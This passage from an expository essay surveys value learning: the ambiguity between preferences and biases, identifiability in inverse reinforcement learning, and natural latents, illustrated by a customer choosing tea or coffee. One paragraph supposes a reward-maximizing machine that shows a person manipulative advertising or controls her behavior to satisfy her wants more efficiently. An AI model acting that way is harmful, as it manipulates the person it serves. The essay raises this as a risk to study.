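Penalizing slow planners may not rule out the indifferent and greedy pairs. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that add a penalty for running time. The indifferent pair avoids the penalty because its planner ignores the reward and runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair is slow because its planner checks the reward for every available action, and each check runs the whole policy. It can avoid the penalty if the planner may read the reward function's source code, since the planner can then recognize that the reward is only a wrapper around the policy and run the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this.

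People have also suggested limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. Neither limit would exclude both the indifferent pair, which has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair, which has a very simple planner. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could then use the indifferent pair for some situations and the greedy pair for the rest. For example, the observer might treat Marta as following a script on weekdays and as a perfect maximizer at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect a sensible pair to be simpler than this kind of combination.

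### The conjecture about sensible explanations

The argument so far shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. To conclude that simplicity would mislead an observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the sensible pair to be noticeably more complex. They conjecture this but don't prove it. It would be hard to prove because "sensible" here means agreeing with human judgments about rationality, and writing those judgments down precisely would nearly solve the original problem.

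One of their three arguments for the conjecture concerns the amount of detail in human bias. The polite explanation of Marta implies that she loses nothing in the café or at home and 2 units at her friend's house. An explanation of a real person implies a figure like this for every situation. For example, people offer different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete explanation would have to reproduce each of these effects. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such detail, because the indifferent and greedy planners never lose anything and the anti-greedy planner loses the same amount at every step.

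A second argument is that judgments of rationality depend on who makes them. In one experiment, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a famous puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An explanation of Marta's behavior would therefore reflect the culture and history of whoever endorsed it, and her policy doesn't contain that information. The third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of inferring wants from behavior and haven't found one.

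These arguments make it plausible that the sensible pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Marta's behavior is complex too. If her brain contains something like a reward function and a biased planner, the shortest program for her behavior might work by running one on the other. The degenerate pairs would then need that program plus a wrapper, making them slightly longer than the sensible pair. The proof about degenerate pairs allows this, because it shows only that they are near the minimum.

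Armstrong later restated the case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, which holds that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy. A commenter objected that behavior also contains a great deal of information. The response was that "humans are always fully rational" explains all behavior and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases. But that explanation needs a reward function that contains the entire policy, including every effect of every bias. It is much simpler than the sensible explanation only if no short program could work out the biases from the policy. Nobody has found such a program, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the shortest program, whether or not anyone could find it.

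The reviewer who worried about the constant had also called this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score. The conjecture seems more likely than not, though the arguments for it are much weaker than the earlier proofs. The sign problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its twin would still be within c bits of it.

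### Is this only the problem of induction?

Perhaps this problem isn't unique to preferences. Nobody can deduce that the sun will rise tomorrow without assuming that the future will resemble the past, and people routinely make that assumption. Degenerate pairs also have a counterpart in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by its initial conditions and a set of laws. They could instead put the whole history into the initial conditions and have no laws, or start from nothing and have a single law that lists everything that happens. Physicists still use Occam's razor to choose among these explanations.

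Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a deliberately silly theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity predicts. No observation could favor Einstein's theory over the angels, but this doesn't matter in practice because an engineer would get the same answer from either. Two theories of what a person wants can also make identical predictions about their behavior, but a machine that tried to satisfy those wants would act very differently depending on which theory it used.

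Commenters on the post gave coffee and heroin as examples. Someone who drinks coffee every morning may want it, or she may prefer not to drink it but be unable to wake up without it, in which case a helpful machine should help her cut down. A machine could also reason that because people who try heroin often act as if they want it, perhaps everyone wants it and those who have never tried it are making a mistake. That theory and the theory that users are the ones making a mistake can both fit everything people do.

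Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix contains a similar case about manipulation. If an advertisement is so effective that Marta always orders coffee after seeing it, one theory is that she is rational throughout and the advertisement gives her a new want. Another is that she still wants tea and the advertisement has overridden her planning. A machine that assigns the first theory a very low probability might still show her the advertisement, if the new want is easy enough to satisfy and satisfying it does little damage to the old one. If Marta isn't fully rational, a machine that maximizes her reward has a further reason to control her behavior, because it could make her pursue her wants more efficiently than she does.

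The angels are harmless only if nobody cares about them. As another commenter pointed out, an agent that did care might act differently depending on which theory it believed. So physics and preferences differ in what people use the theories for. A physicist usually wants predictions, and if two inductive rules disagree about tomorrow, the physicist can wait and see which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has every prediction and wants to know the person's preferences.

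The comparison with induction still gives some reason for hope, because people who can live with one unproved assumption can live with another. Assuming that Marta usually gets what she wants takes a single bit, and it would exclude the reversed twin of any explanation on which she mostly succeeds. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions would let an observer infer the rest from data. Deciding which of Marta's habits are biases would take many more bits, though Armstrong suggests that an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true might supply them.

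### Looking inside the person

The theorem treats a person as a black box, so it leaves open whether seeing how Marta reaches her decisions would help. Armstrong and Mindermann's last appendix describes a poker player who holds a very strong hand. Only one pair of hidden cards could beat it, but her opponent is betting as though he has them. She calls, and either of two opposite wants could explain why. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce her opponent by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose.

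Two explanations of a poker player's calls can predict the same behavior but differ in her decision procedure. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's manner and calls if it is below one half. An observer can use this difference to tell the explanations apart only by knowing which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning, and the brain has no labels showing which part that is.

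In a talk in July 2020, Armstrong made the same point with a diagram of an agent in which a box for knowledge and a box for preferences combine to produce actions. If the labels were erased, an observer could swap the two boxes and the diagram would still work. Daniel Filan, an audience member, suggested that the problem came from a notion of preference so thin that anything in a person's head that affects decisions could count. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion was necessary. He said that each fact about how preferences work would rule out many candidates, but that the diagram contained far too few of these facts.

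Filan's suggestion gives some reason to reject the indifferent planner. If preferences are real causes of behavior, as mentalists hold, then a reward function that the planner never uses is a poor candidate for a preference. The suggestion gives less reason to reject the twin, whose reward function affects every decision. An observer who found the relevant quantity in Marta's brain would still have to decide whether it measured how good a drink was or how bad.

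### Intervening instead of watching

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a related ambiguity between a person's biases and their surroundings. In their model, someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose Marta chooses between two cafés whose tea is good 80% and 40% of the time. She misjudges one cup in four, mistaking good tea for bad or bad for good, so the cafés seem to her to serve good tea 65% and 45% of the time. A person with perfect judgment, whose cafés served good tea 65% and 45% of the time, would make the same choices with the same probabilities. The observer could not tell the two people apart, however long they watched. In simulations, every classifier that Biechy and colleagues tried did no better than chance.

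Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by interfering. A person with this bias tends to discount bad results from an option she already believes is good. If the observer secretly and repeatedly makes her favorite option fail, an unbiased person will give up on it and a biased one will keep going back. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds separated the two types in at least 90% of the distributions' probability, though they say that so many forced failures would be far too disruptive for real use. The method fails for some fixed biases that don't depend on belief.

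This success doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. How Marta would react to a run of spoiled tea is part of her policy, so their observer already knows it. Biechy and colleagues can draw a conclusion from her reaction because their model allows only two types of person, and both types pursue good results by the same rule. They acknowledge that their guarantees hold only relative to the types the model allows.

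Asking Marta directly may be a gentler intervention, but it still requires the assumption that she means what she says. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce identical records of a person's life but in which different actions would best satisfy that person's preferences. Any method that uses only the records must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds, however long the records are. The paper notes that a reliable declaration of the person's preferences could distinguish the worlds. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already has every declaration Marta would ever make, and still has to assume that she means them.

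## How much behavior reveals once a planner is assumed

Economists and machine-learning researchers, unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, start by assuming a planner. Assuming that Marta tends to choose what she likes better rules out the reversed twin but leaves some ambiguity about her reward function. Researchers have worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains for the most common planners.

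### Models of choice

An action can bring rewards later as well as now, so these models compare actions by their long-run value. Q(s, a) is the total reward Marta can expect if she takes action a in situation s and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Exponential discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

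In the simplest model, Marta always takes an action with the highest Q. In the softmax model, she takes better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)).

The sum runs over all the actions b open to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. If she orders tea nine times in ten and coffee otherwise, then β times the difference in Q between tea and coffee is log 9, or about 2.2. The observer learns only this product, so he can't tell a strong preference with a low β from a weak preference with a high one.

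A softmax Marta still reveals more than a perfect optimizer would. If she ordered tea every time, the observer would know that tea was her favorite, but not by how much, or whether she liked coffee better than water. Her occasional lapses provide that information.

Marta's coffees may not be lapses. In their August 2026 survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pranjal Rawat and John Rust point out that economists and machine-learning researchers use the same formula but explain the randomness differently. Economists suppose that Marta always does what is best for her at that moment, and that she sometimes chooses coffee because of passing moods the observer can't see. Some machine-learning researchers treat the coffees as errors. A machine that treated them as errors would bring her tea every time, while one that attributed them to moods would first ask which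 she wanted.

### Same behavior, different rewards

Suppose Marta is standing outside a café. She can walk in or go home, and if she walks in she can order tea or coffee. Her discount factor is 0.9. Here are two reward functions for her.

| Action | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Walk in | −1 | 8 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 |
| Order tea | 5 | −5 |
| Order coffee | 2 | −8 |

Under A, she mildly dislikes walking into cafés and enjoys both drinks. Under B, she loves walking into cafés and dislikes both drinks. Yet walking in is worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 under A and 8 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 under B, and tea beats coffee by 3 under both. Both a perfect optimizer and a softmax chooser would therefore behave the same way with either reward.

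B comes from A by potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Then set

R_B(s, a, s′) = R_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 10 inside the café and 0 everywhere else. Marta gains 9 points (10 discounted by one step) on the way in and loses 10 once she is there. The two changes cancel in every comparison she makes, so the observer can tell that she prefers tea to coffee, but not whether she likes tea at all.

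Chance can also make behavior ambiguous. Suppose the house special is tea half the time and coffee the other half. Someone who values tea at 4 and coffee at 0 will order it as often as someone with the opposite values, because it is worth 2 on average to both. If Marta could get tea and coffee only by ordering the special, her behavior wouldn't reveal which she prefers.

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions produce the same softmax behavior exactly when they differ by potential shaping, by a redistribution of reward among chance outcomes that keeps every average the same, or by both. They proved the same for a related model, maximum causal entropy, in which Marta gets some reward for keeping her choices varied. They suggest that this model could describe people who avoid plans that are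 easy to botch, such as a train journey with tight connections that saves only a little time over the direct route.

Neither ambiguity matters while Marta's circumstances stay the same. Every reward function that fits a softmax chooser ranks all possible policies in the same order, so a machine that used B to advise her at this café would give the same advice as one that used A. The reward functions that fit a perfect optimizer agree only about which actions are best. They can rank everything else differently, except in a few special cases such as a single situation with two options.

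### Rewards, beliefs and patience

So far the observer has also known Marta's discount factor and what she expects to happen. Suppose the café sells a card that costs money today and makes tea cheaper for a year, and Marta never buys it. She may not care much about the saving, she may be impatient, or she may think the café will close by spring.

Rawat and Rust explain that a policy generally can't determine rewards, beliefs and the discount factor together. There are more unknowns than free numbers in the policy. With ten situations and three actions in each, Marta's policy contains 20 free numbers, since the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. Her rewards alone are 30 numbers if they depend only on the situation and the action. Her beliefs about what follows each action add another 270, and her discount factor adds one more.

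To recover one of these, economists have to restrict the others. They commonly assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, and they can estimate those probabilities from data. They often assume a value for the discount factor too, although Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord showed that under rational expectations, certain restrictions on rewards are enough to identify it. When the reward is easy to guess, economists can recover beliefs instead. In a study of professional tennis, Axel Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game, and used their serves to infer what they believed about their chances.

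Even when beliefs and the discount factor are known, the rewards remain ambiguous. An observer can resolve the ambiguity by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each situation. In a study of people reading serialized fiction, Lee and colleagues set the reward for stopping at zero. Economists call this a normalization, but it can lead to wrong conclusions about preferences. Suppose an observer of Marta sets going home and ordering coffee at zero. Tea is then worth 3, and walking in must be worth 0.8 to keep its total at 3.5. If A is the truth, Marta dislikes walking in, and the observer concludes that she enjoys it only because he assumed she is indifferent to coffee. The model still fits her behavior perfectly, so watching her longer in the same circumstances would not expose the mistake.

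### Predictions that survive

Some predictions about new circumstances don't depend on which reward function the observer picks. If the café runs out of tea, walking in is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 under A and 8 − 0.9 × 8 = 0.8 under B. If the café adds a charge that lowers the reward for every tea by 2, walking in is worth 1.7 under both. If two reward functions predict the same behavior for a softmax chooser, they still do after an option is removed or a known amount is added to a reward. For a perfect optimizer, their predictions can differ after such a change, because someone who has only ever ordered tea has given no evidence about what she would do without it.

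Other predictions fail because they depend on whether the observer uses A or B. Suppose the café is now closed nine days in ten, and Marta can find out only by trying the door. Under A, walking in is worth −0.55, so she should go home. Under B, if the observer took the 8 points to be for walking in, whatever she finds inside, then walking in is worth 7.55, and she should be keener to do it than before. Predictions about proportional changes fail too. If she came to value tea twice as much, its reward would rise to 10 under A but fall to −10 under B, making it worse than coffee.

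Rawat and Rust cite work by two groups of economists who showed that important classes of predictions survive this kind of ambiguity, while others depend on the restrictions the observer imposed. For the latter, Skalse and Abate proved that if the new circumstances change how actions lead to outcomes in even one situation, or if the observer applies the reward with a different discount factor, some reward functions that fit her behavior equally well will disagree as much as two reward functions can. A small change is enough because Φ can be as large as the observer likes, and the errors cancel only if the discount factor and the dynamics are exactly right.

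### Watching in different surroundings

Since changed circumstances separate A from B, an observer can use them as evidence. Suppose Marta is a softmax chooser with β = 1, and going home is worth zero. When the café is always open, she walks in on 97% of days, which implies that walking in is worth 3.5. Then the café starts closing at random on half of all days. She now tries the door on 78% of days, which implies that trying it is worth 1.25. If w is the reward for walking in and t is the reward for tea, then

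w + 0.9t = 3.5 and w + 0.45t = 1.25.

The only solution is t = 5 and w = −1, so A is right and B is wrong. If B were right, she would have tried the door on 99.7% of days.

In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied a learner who chooses which environments to watch a person in. By choosing well, the learner can recover the reward function except for a constant added to every reward. Haoyang Cao and colleagues later showed that two environments can be enough if their dynamics differ sufficiently, but their condition for this was hard to check in practice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with an equivalent condition that a computer can check directly.

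Their method starts with a person who follows the maximum causal entropy model. If π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in situation s, her reward must have the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here λ is the weight she puts on variety, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and v(s) is the value to her of being in situation s. Her behavior in one environment is consistent with any choice of v, which leaves n unknowns for n situations. Behavior in a second environment gives another expression for the same reward, with n more unknowns. Setting the two expressions equal gives one equation for every combination of situation and action. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when these equations determine all but one of the 2n unknowns, which means that their matrix has rank 2n − 1. Rolland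 and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 situations and 5 actions, and every pair met this condition.

The environments can also be identical if the people differ in patience. Suppose Marta's sister has the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5. Walking in is worth only 1.5 to her, and comparing the sisters again gives t = 5. This works only if their actions make enough difference to what happens next, since patience has no effect on a choice that doesn't change what happens later. Two people with the same rewards may be hard to find, but Rolland and colleagues note that observing one person who adapts to a changing environment would work as well, as long as her rewards don't change with it.

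For Marta, that means she must know about the new opening hours. If she hasn't noticed that the café is now often closed, she will keep trying the door on 97% of days, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude she doesn't care about tea. The environments also have to differ by a reasonable amount. If the café closed on only one day in a hundred, the two equations would be nearly identical, and an error of 0.05 in the estimated value of walking in would change the estimate of t by more than 5.

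### Wants that choices can't affect

Some parts of a reward function can't be recovered, however many people and environments the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. Marta may love sunshine, but adding 10 points to the reward for everything she does on sunny days wouldn't change any of her choices.

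The observer may still be able to predict what she will do. If watching someone in the new environment would reveal nothing further about the reward, every reward function that fits the old environments gives the right behavior in the new one. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where a random wind pushed them. After watching four agents, each with a different pattern of winds, they learned nothing more about the reward from additional agents and still hadn't identified it. But the reward they had was good enough to compute the best behavior under a wind pattern that none of the agents had faced.

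A reward like that is enough to predict whether Marta will go to the café, but it would leave out something important for someone deciding whether she would be happier in Seville than in Bergen.

### Few dimensions, fewer observations

An observer can also narrow down the reward by assuming that it depends on a few known features. Rolland and colleagues tried this on a model of a firm choosing how much to invest, in which productivity is exogenous. They couldn't identify the reward from two environments. When they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover it exactly.

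Having few features also reduces the amount of data an observer needs. In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng considered a learner who knows k features and watches complete runs of someone's behavior. They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner can do nearly as well as that person, to within ε, after

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

runs. If k is 1,000, γ is 0.99, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, this comes to about 21 billion runs. If k is 10, it comes to about 120 million, which is nearly 200 times fewer.

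According to an informal argument based on this bound, people's inconsistency might be good news for anyone trying to learn what they want. If the brain passes what a person wants through a narrow channel, we should expect inconsistency, as with any lossy compression, and the compressed version might have few enough dimensions to learn. One suggested test is to check whether predictions of a person's answers stop improving much after about 150 pairwise comparisons, as they should if preferences have about ten dimensions.

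The author spent only a few hours on the argument, and is confident about its direction but not its numbers. They don't claim to know what the narrow channel is, and they warn that a 200-fold saving doesn't make the problem easy, because 120 million runs at one a day would take more than 300,000 years.

Abbeel and Ng's bound gives a number of runs that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so it doesn't show that high-dimensional preferences are unlearnable. It also assumes that the learner already knows which features matter. A critic of the argument made a similar point about simplicity. A single number can place something on a scale of goodness, but only for someone who already understands the scale, and explaining the scale could take a great deal of information. The bound also doesn't remove any of the ambiguity in the reward. Rawat and Rust note that Abbeel and Ng's method can match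 a person's performance without identifying the person's weights on the features.

### When the assumed planner is wrong

All of these results assume that the observer has the right model of how Marta chooses, but no simple model of a human being is exactly right. Skalse and Abate considered a person who chooses according to one model and an observer who infers the person's reward using another. They worked out which differences between the two models would still let the observer infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly.

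An observer who assumes softmax has room for error only in β, and a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward. The same is true of the weight on variety in the causal entropy model. An observer who assumes perfect optimization has no room for error.

The softmax assumption does better if the observer wants to know only which actions are best. It gives the right answer for anyone who takes each available action at least occasionally and the best one most often, however often they take the others. That covers a lot of ordinary carelessness, but not a bias that makes someone usually choose the wrong action. The observer would still wrongly conclude that Erna, who politely leaves the last apple every time, prefers to leave it.

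Errors about discounting or dynamics can do much more damage. Suppose Marta's discount factor is 0.90 but the observer takes it to be 0.91. The observer knows from her behavior that walking in is worth 3.5 in total. If the observer guesses that tea is worth 5, the inferred reward for walking in is −1.05, close to the true −1. But her behavior would fit just as well if tea were worth 1,005, coffee 1,002 and walking in −911.05. With those values and her real discount factor, the trip would be worth −6.55, so a machine that used them would advise her to go home.

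Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. They measure the distance between two reward functions by removing the differences that don't affect how the functions rank policies and comparing what is left. This distance runs from 0 for reward functions that rank all policies alike to 1 for exact opposites. If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the dynamics, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. The proofs cover every model whose behavior is unaffected by the corresponding ambiguity, so a more realistic model of choice could easily have the same problem.

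This claim is only about what can be guaranteed, and an observer who favored small numbers would have avoided the disaster in the café. But favoring small numbers adds another assumption about Marta, and Skalse and Abate report that most of their analysis still holds when they add such assumptions.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to the largest possible error in the inferred reward. This result is less worrying than it looks because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. If Marta orders tea 50.1% of the time and coffee the rest, a slightly unlucky sample will make it look as though she prefers coffee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that rewards that make people nearly indifferent may be unlikely and that an observer could reasonably exclude them.

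### Wants that change with the date

People probably don't discount exponentially at all. Psychologists and economists have found that hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), often fits human behavior better. It also makes preferences change as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

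−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

This person's behavior depends on how they deal with the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys the membership. All three have the same reward function and discounting.

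An observer who assumed exponential discounting and perfect optimization would badly misread the naive person's preferences. Someone who pays for a membership and then goes home could have gone home without paying. The observer would therefore have to conclude that they enjoy paying for memberships, and a machine that tried to help them based on that conclusion might buy them another one.

Skalse and Abate show that even if the observer knows exactly how a person discounts and deals with the conflict, many reward functions still fit the person's behavior. In nearly every environment, some of those functions give different predictions of what the person would do with a different discount function. This matters to anyone who thinks a person's real preferences are the ones they would act on if they were consistent over time. They leave open which of the three types describes people best.

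## Whether the two sets of theorems conflict

Economists and machine-learning researchers who recover part of a reward function from behavior assume a planner, but Wentworth and Lorell assume nothing about planners. If the natural latent over Marta's behavior were her liking for tea, they would seem to have recovered a preference without such an assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved impossible.

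Neither paper discusses the other's result, and no published work seems to have tested whether planner–reward pairs satisfy the natural latent conditions. The comparison below is therefore derived from the two papers' definitions and uses made-up examples.

Some earlier remarks come close to it. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how to direct a machine at what a person values, takes up a problem Wentworth posed about latent variables. It also cites Armstrong's argument against learning to split a person into wants, beliefs and irrationality. The essay predates the natural latent conditions and doesn't use them. A participant in an online discussion observed that natural latents are unique only up to relabeling, and that equivalent latents may still differ in ways we care about. The participant was worried about the reflective parts of human thought, but the same problem arises for a preference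 for tea.

### Why there is no contradiction

An exact natural latent can be computed from a single batch of behavior. Two planner–reward pairs that produce the same policy predict the same batches with the same probabilities, so they lead to the same natural latent, which therefore can't be used to tell which pair is correct. For example, the natural latent over Marta's orders is the same whether she wants tea and pursues it or is really her twin, who wants coffee and reliably acts against her own wants. An approximate natural latent could contain information that isn't in her behavior, but at most ε bits.

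*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* calls such explanations "prediction-identical" and points out that no data will change their relative probability. An observer who initially thinks the twin is a thousand times less likely than Marta will still think so after watching a lifetime of orders.

An observer could still use the natural latent conditions as a filter, counting a reward function as someone's preferences only if it is a natural latent over that person's behavior. This rule is a normative assumption because the behavior doesn't imply it, but it might be a good one if it removed the degenerate pairs.

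### Testing the degenerate pairs

Suppose an observer assigns each person in a population a reward function by a fixed recipe, such as "1 for whatever the person does" or "0 for everything". The reward function is then a latent that can vary from person to person, and the observer can check it for mediation and redundancy.

The observer has to test the reward function alone, because a complete planner–reward pair always reproduces the person's policy. Under every recipe, the pairs therefore carry the same information as the policies, so the observer can't distinguish between recipes by applying the conditions to the pairs.

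Suppose that, for each person, three independent coin tosses determine whether they always order tea or always order coffee, whether they start a diary on New Year's Day, and whether they send a card on Valentine's Day. January's record includes the drink and the diary, and February's includes the drink and the card. The sensible explanation is that people order the drink they like, and that diaries and cards are customs they follow without caring about them.

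| Explanation | Information in the reward (bits) | Uncertainty left by one month (bits) | Information the months still share (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy planner | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy planner | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sensible, reversed | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The greedy planner's reward copies the whole policy, so it mediates. But it isn't redundant, because nobody can tell from a person's behavior in January whether they will send a card. The anti-greedy planner's reward isn't redundant either, for the same reason. The indifferent planner's zero reward is trivially redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because it doesn't explain why people who order tea in January also order tea in February.

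R and −R carry the same information, so the reversed explanation passes whenever the original does, in any population and with any split.

The filter does exclude reversals that apply to only some of the people. An observer might propose that only people born on even dates want the opposite of what they order. Neither month reveals anyone's birthday, so this reward function isn't redundant. For a thousand people, the filter reduces 2^1000 possible patterns of reversal to two, in which either nobody's preferences are reversed or everybody's are. This relies on the assumption that people who act alike want the same things. If some of the tea-drinkers secretly prefer coffee, as Marta might if she were keeping up appearances for the tea company, the filter rejects the true explanation.

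Whether a reward passes the filter also depends on what each batch leaves out. If the observer compared two years instead of two months, each year would include both New Year's Day and Valentine's Day and would reveal the whole policy. The greedy reward would then pass, and the sensible one would fail because the two years would still share two bits, about diaries and cards. Larger batches make a natural latent easier to recover, but they also bring it closer to a copy of the policy. In the extreme case, Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy, and the filter no longer excludes the copy.

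### A taste and a habit

Even monthly batches can fail to isolate a preference. In another imaginary population, an office worker brings each colleague a tray every day with a cup of tea and a cup of coffee in random positions. Half of the colleagues prefer tea and half prefer coffee. On half of the days, a colleague is reading when the tray arrives. Half of the colleagues still take the drink they prefer when they are reading, and the other half habitually take the left-hand cup, whatever is in it. The habit is independent of the preference, so each carries one bit.

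The observer learns a person's taste on any day when the person isn't reading. The habit shows on any day when the person is reading and the preferred drink is on the right, which happens one day in four. The probability that a month of 30 trays has no such day is (3/4)^30, so only about 0.0002 bits of uncertainty remain after one month. An observer who knows both the taste and the habit learns nothing about one month from the other.

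The natural latent between two months therefore has four values and carries two bits, one of preference and one of bias. The preference alone is redundant, but it leaves one bit unexplained, because the people who reach left in January also reach left in February. A reward function that copies the policy passes the filter, since this office has exactly four policies. So the filter now accepts the greedy pair and rejects the true preference.

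The theorem also doesn't show how to divide the latent into its parts. The observer could split its four values into two pairs in three ways: by taste, by habit, or by whether a person is in the group of tea-lovers who reach left and coffee-lovers who don't. These divisions are equally good in terms of mediation and redundancy.

Taking the nearest cup might also be a preference rather than a bias, since it saves effort and people like to save effort. According to *other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, which lists further consequences of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, no simple definition can separate biases from preferences without a connection to human judgment.

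### Asking as well as watching

The observer can do better with two channels, by keeping January's trays and having someone ask each person ten times in February which drink they like better. If people answer correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors, and the left-hand habit doesn't affect their answers, then ten answers leave about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the taste and a whole bit about the habit. The taste is now the natural latent, because it is the only thing the trays and the answers have in common. The greedy reward fails again, because it includes the habit.

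Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player can be understood in the same way. She called with a strong hand, either because she wanted the money or because she wanted to let her opponent win. In a footnote, they grant that in practice we could tell which by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knows her opponent's cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* acknowledges the same objection. When she can't see his cards, many hands would reveal both what she wants and whether she judges her chances from the cards or from his manner. When she knows his cards, her play reveals only what she wants, so her preference is the only thing that both kinds of hand reveal.

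According to the footnote, anyone who interprets another human being has already made a huge number of normative assumptions. One assumption here is that the player tries to bring about the result she wants. Without it, the observer could tell the two kinds of player apart but couldn't say which kind wants the money.

### When the distortions overlap

The office survey worked because the habit affected only one channel. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research in which question order changed how people assessed their own values. If the people who reach left also tend to name whichever drink the questioner mentions first, one disposition distorts both channels, and the natural latent has two bits again.

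A partial overlap also causes trouble, because two channels can isolate a preference only if their distortions are statistically independent as well as different. Suppose half of the people have each tendency, and nine in ten have either both or neither. With long enough records, the trays and the answers would still share about 0.53 bits once everyone's taste was known, so taste would no longer mediate between them. The habit still wouldn't be redundant, and no exact natural latent would exist.

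A wish to please can easily affect both channels. Suppose the boss sometimes says which drink is best today, either before the tray arrives or before the question, and half of the staff go along with it. On days when the boss says nothing, the staff behave as before. Both channels now reveal taste and the wish to please, so the natural latent contains these two bits but still excludes the left-hand habit.

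The tea company is a worse case because it always wants the same answer. Assume that half of its employees prefer tea and that half, independently of taste, take tea and praise it whenever anyone might notice. Three quarters of the employees then look like tea-lovers in both their orders and their remarks, and a third of those prefer coffee. The natural latent, whether someone looks like a tea-lover, carries 0.81 bits, but only 0.31 of them are about taste. The observer can't learn more about taste by collecting more orders and remarks of the same kind.

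A third channel can expose some distortions. Suppose the staff whose boss recommends drinks also keep private notes on what they enjoyed, unaffected by the wish to please. Taste shows in all three channels but doesn't mediate, because the trays and answers still share the wish to please. Taste and the wish to please together do mediate, but the notes show only taste, so the pair isn't redundant. No natural latent therefore exists over the three channels, and the observer can infer that two of them share something the third lacks. This check can't detect a distortion that reaches every channel. If Marta has convinced herself that she likes tea, her private notes will match her orders.

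Keeping only what the channels share can also discard real wants. A person may badly want something and never mention it, or sincerely want to drink less and never manage it. Each of these wants appears in only one channel, just as the left-hand habit does. An observer who discards them assumes that a want would have shown up in both words and actions, which is an assumption about planners. Measurements can partly establish how independent the distortions are in real people, but they can't settle which of the discarded influences were wants.

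People seem to make similar assumptions about themselves. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* describes someone who enjoys a Mexican dish called escamoles, learns that it consists of ant larvae, and feels disgusted. On reflection, the diner partly discounts the disgust, because a built-in aversion to putting insects in one's mouth would have caused it anyway. This is an example of explaining away in probability theory, where finding one cause of a signal makes other causes less likely. But the diner must already regard the aversion as separate from their values, since otherwise they would have no reason to discount the disgust.

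### Fixing the direction

Suppose the distortions are independent, and the observer finds a natural latent with two values. People with value 1 take tea and say they like it, while people with value 0 do the same with coffee. This behavior still fits the reversed explanation, in which everyone prefers the other drink, avoids it and lies about their preference.

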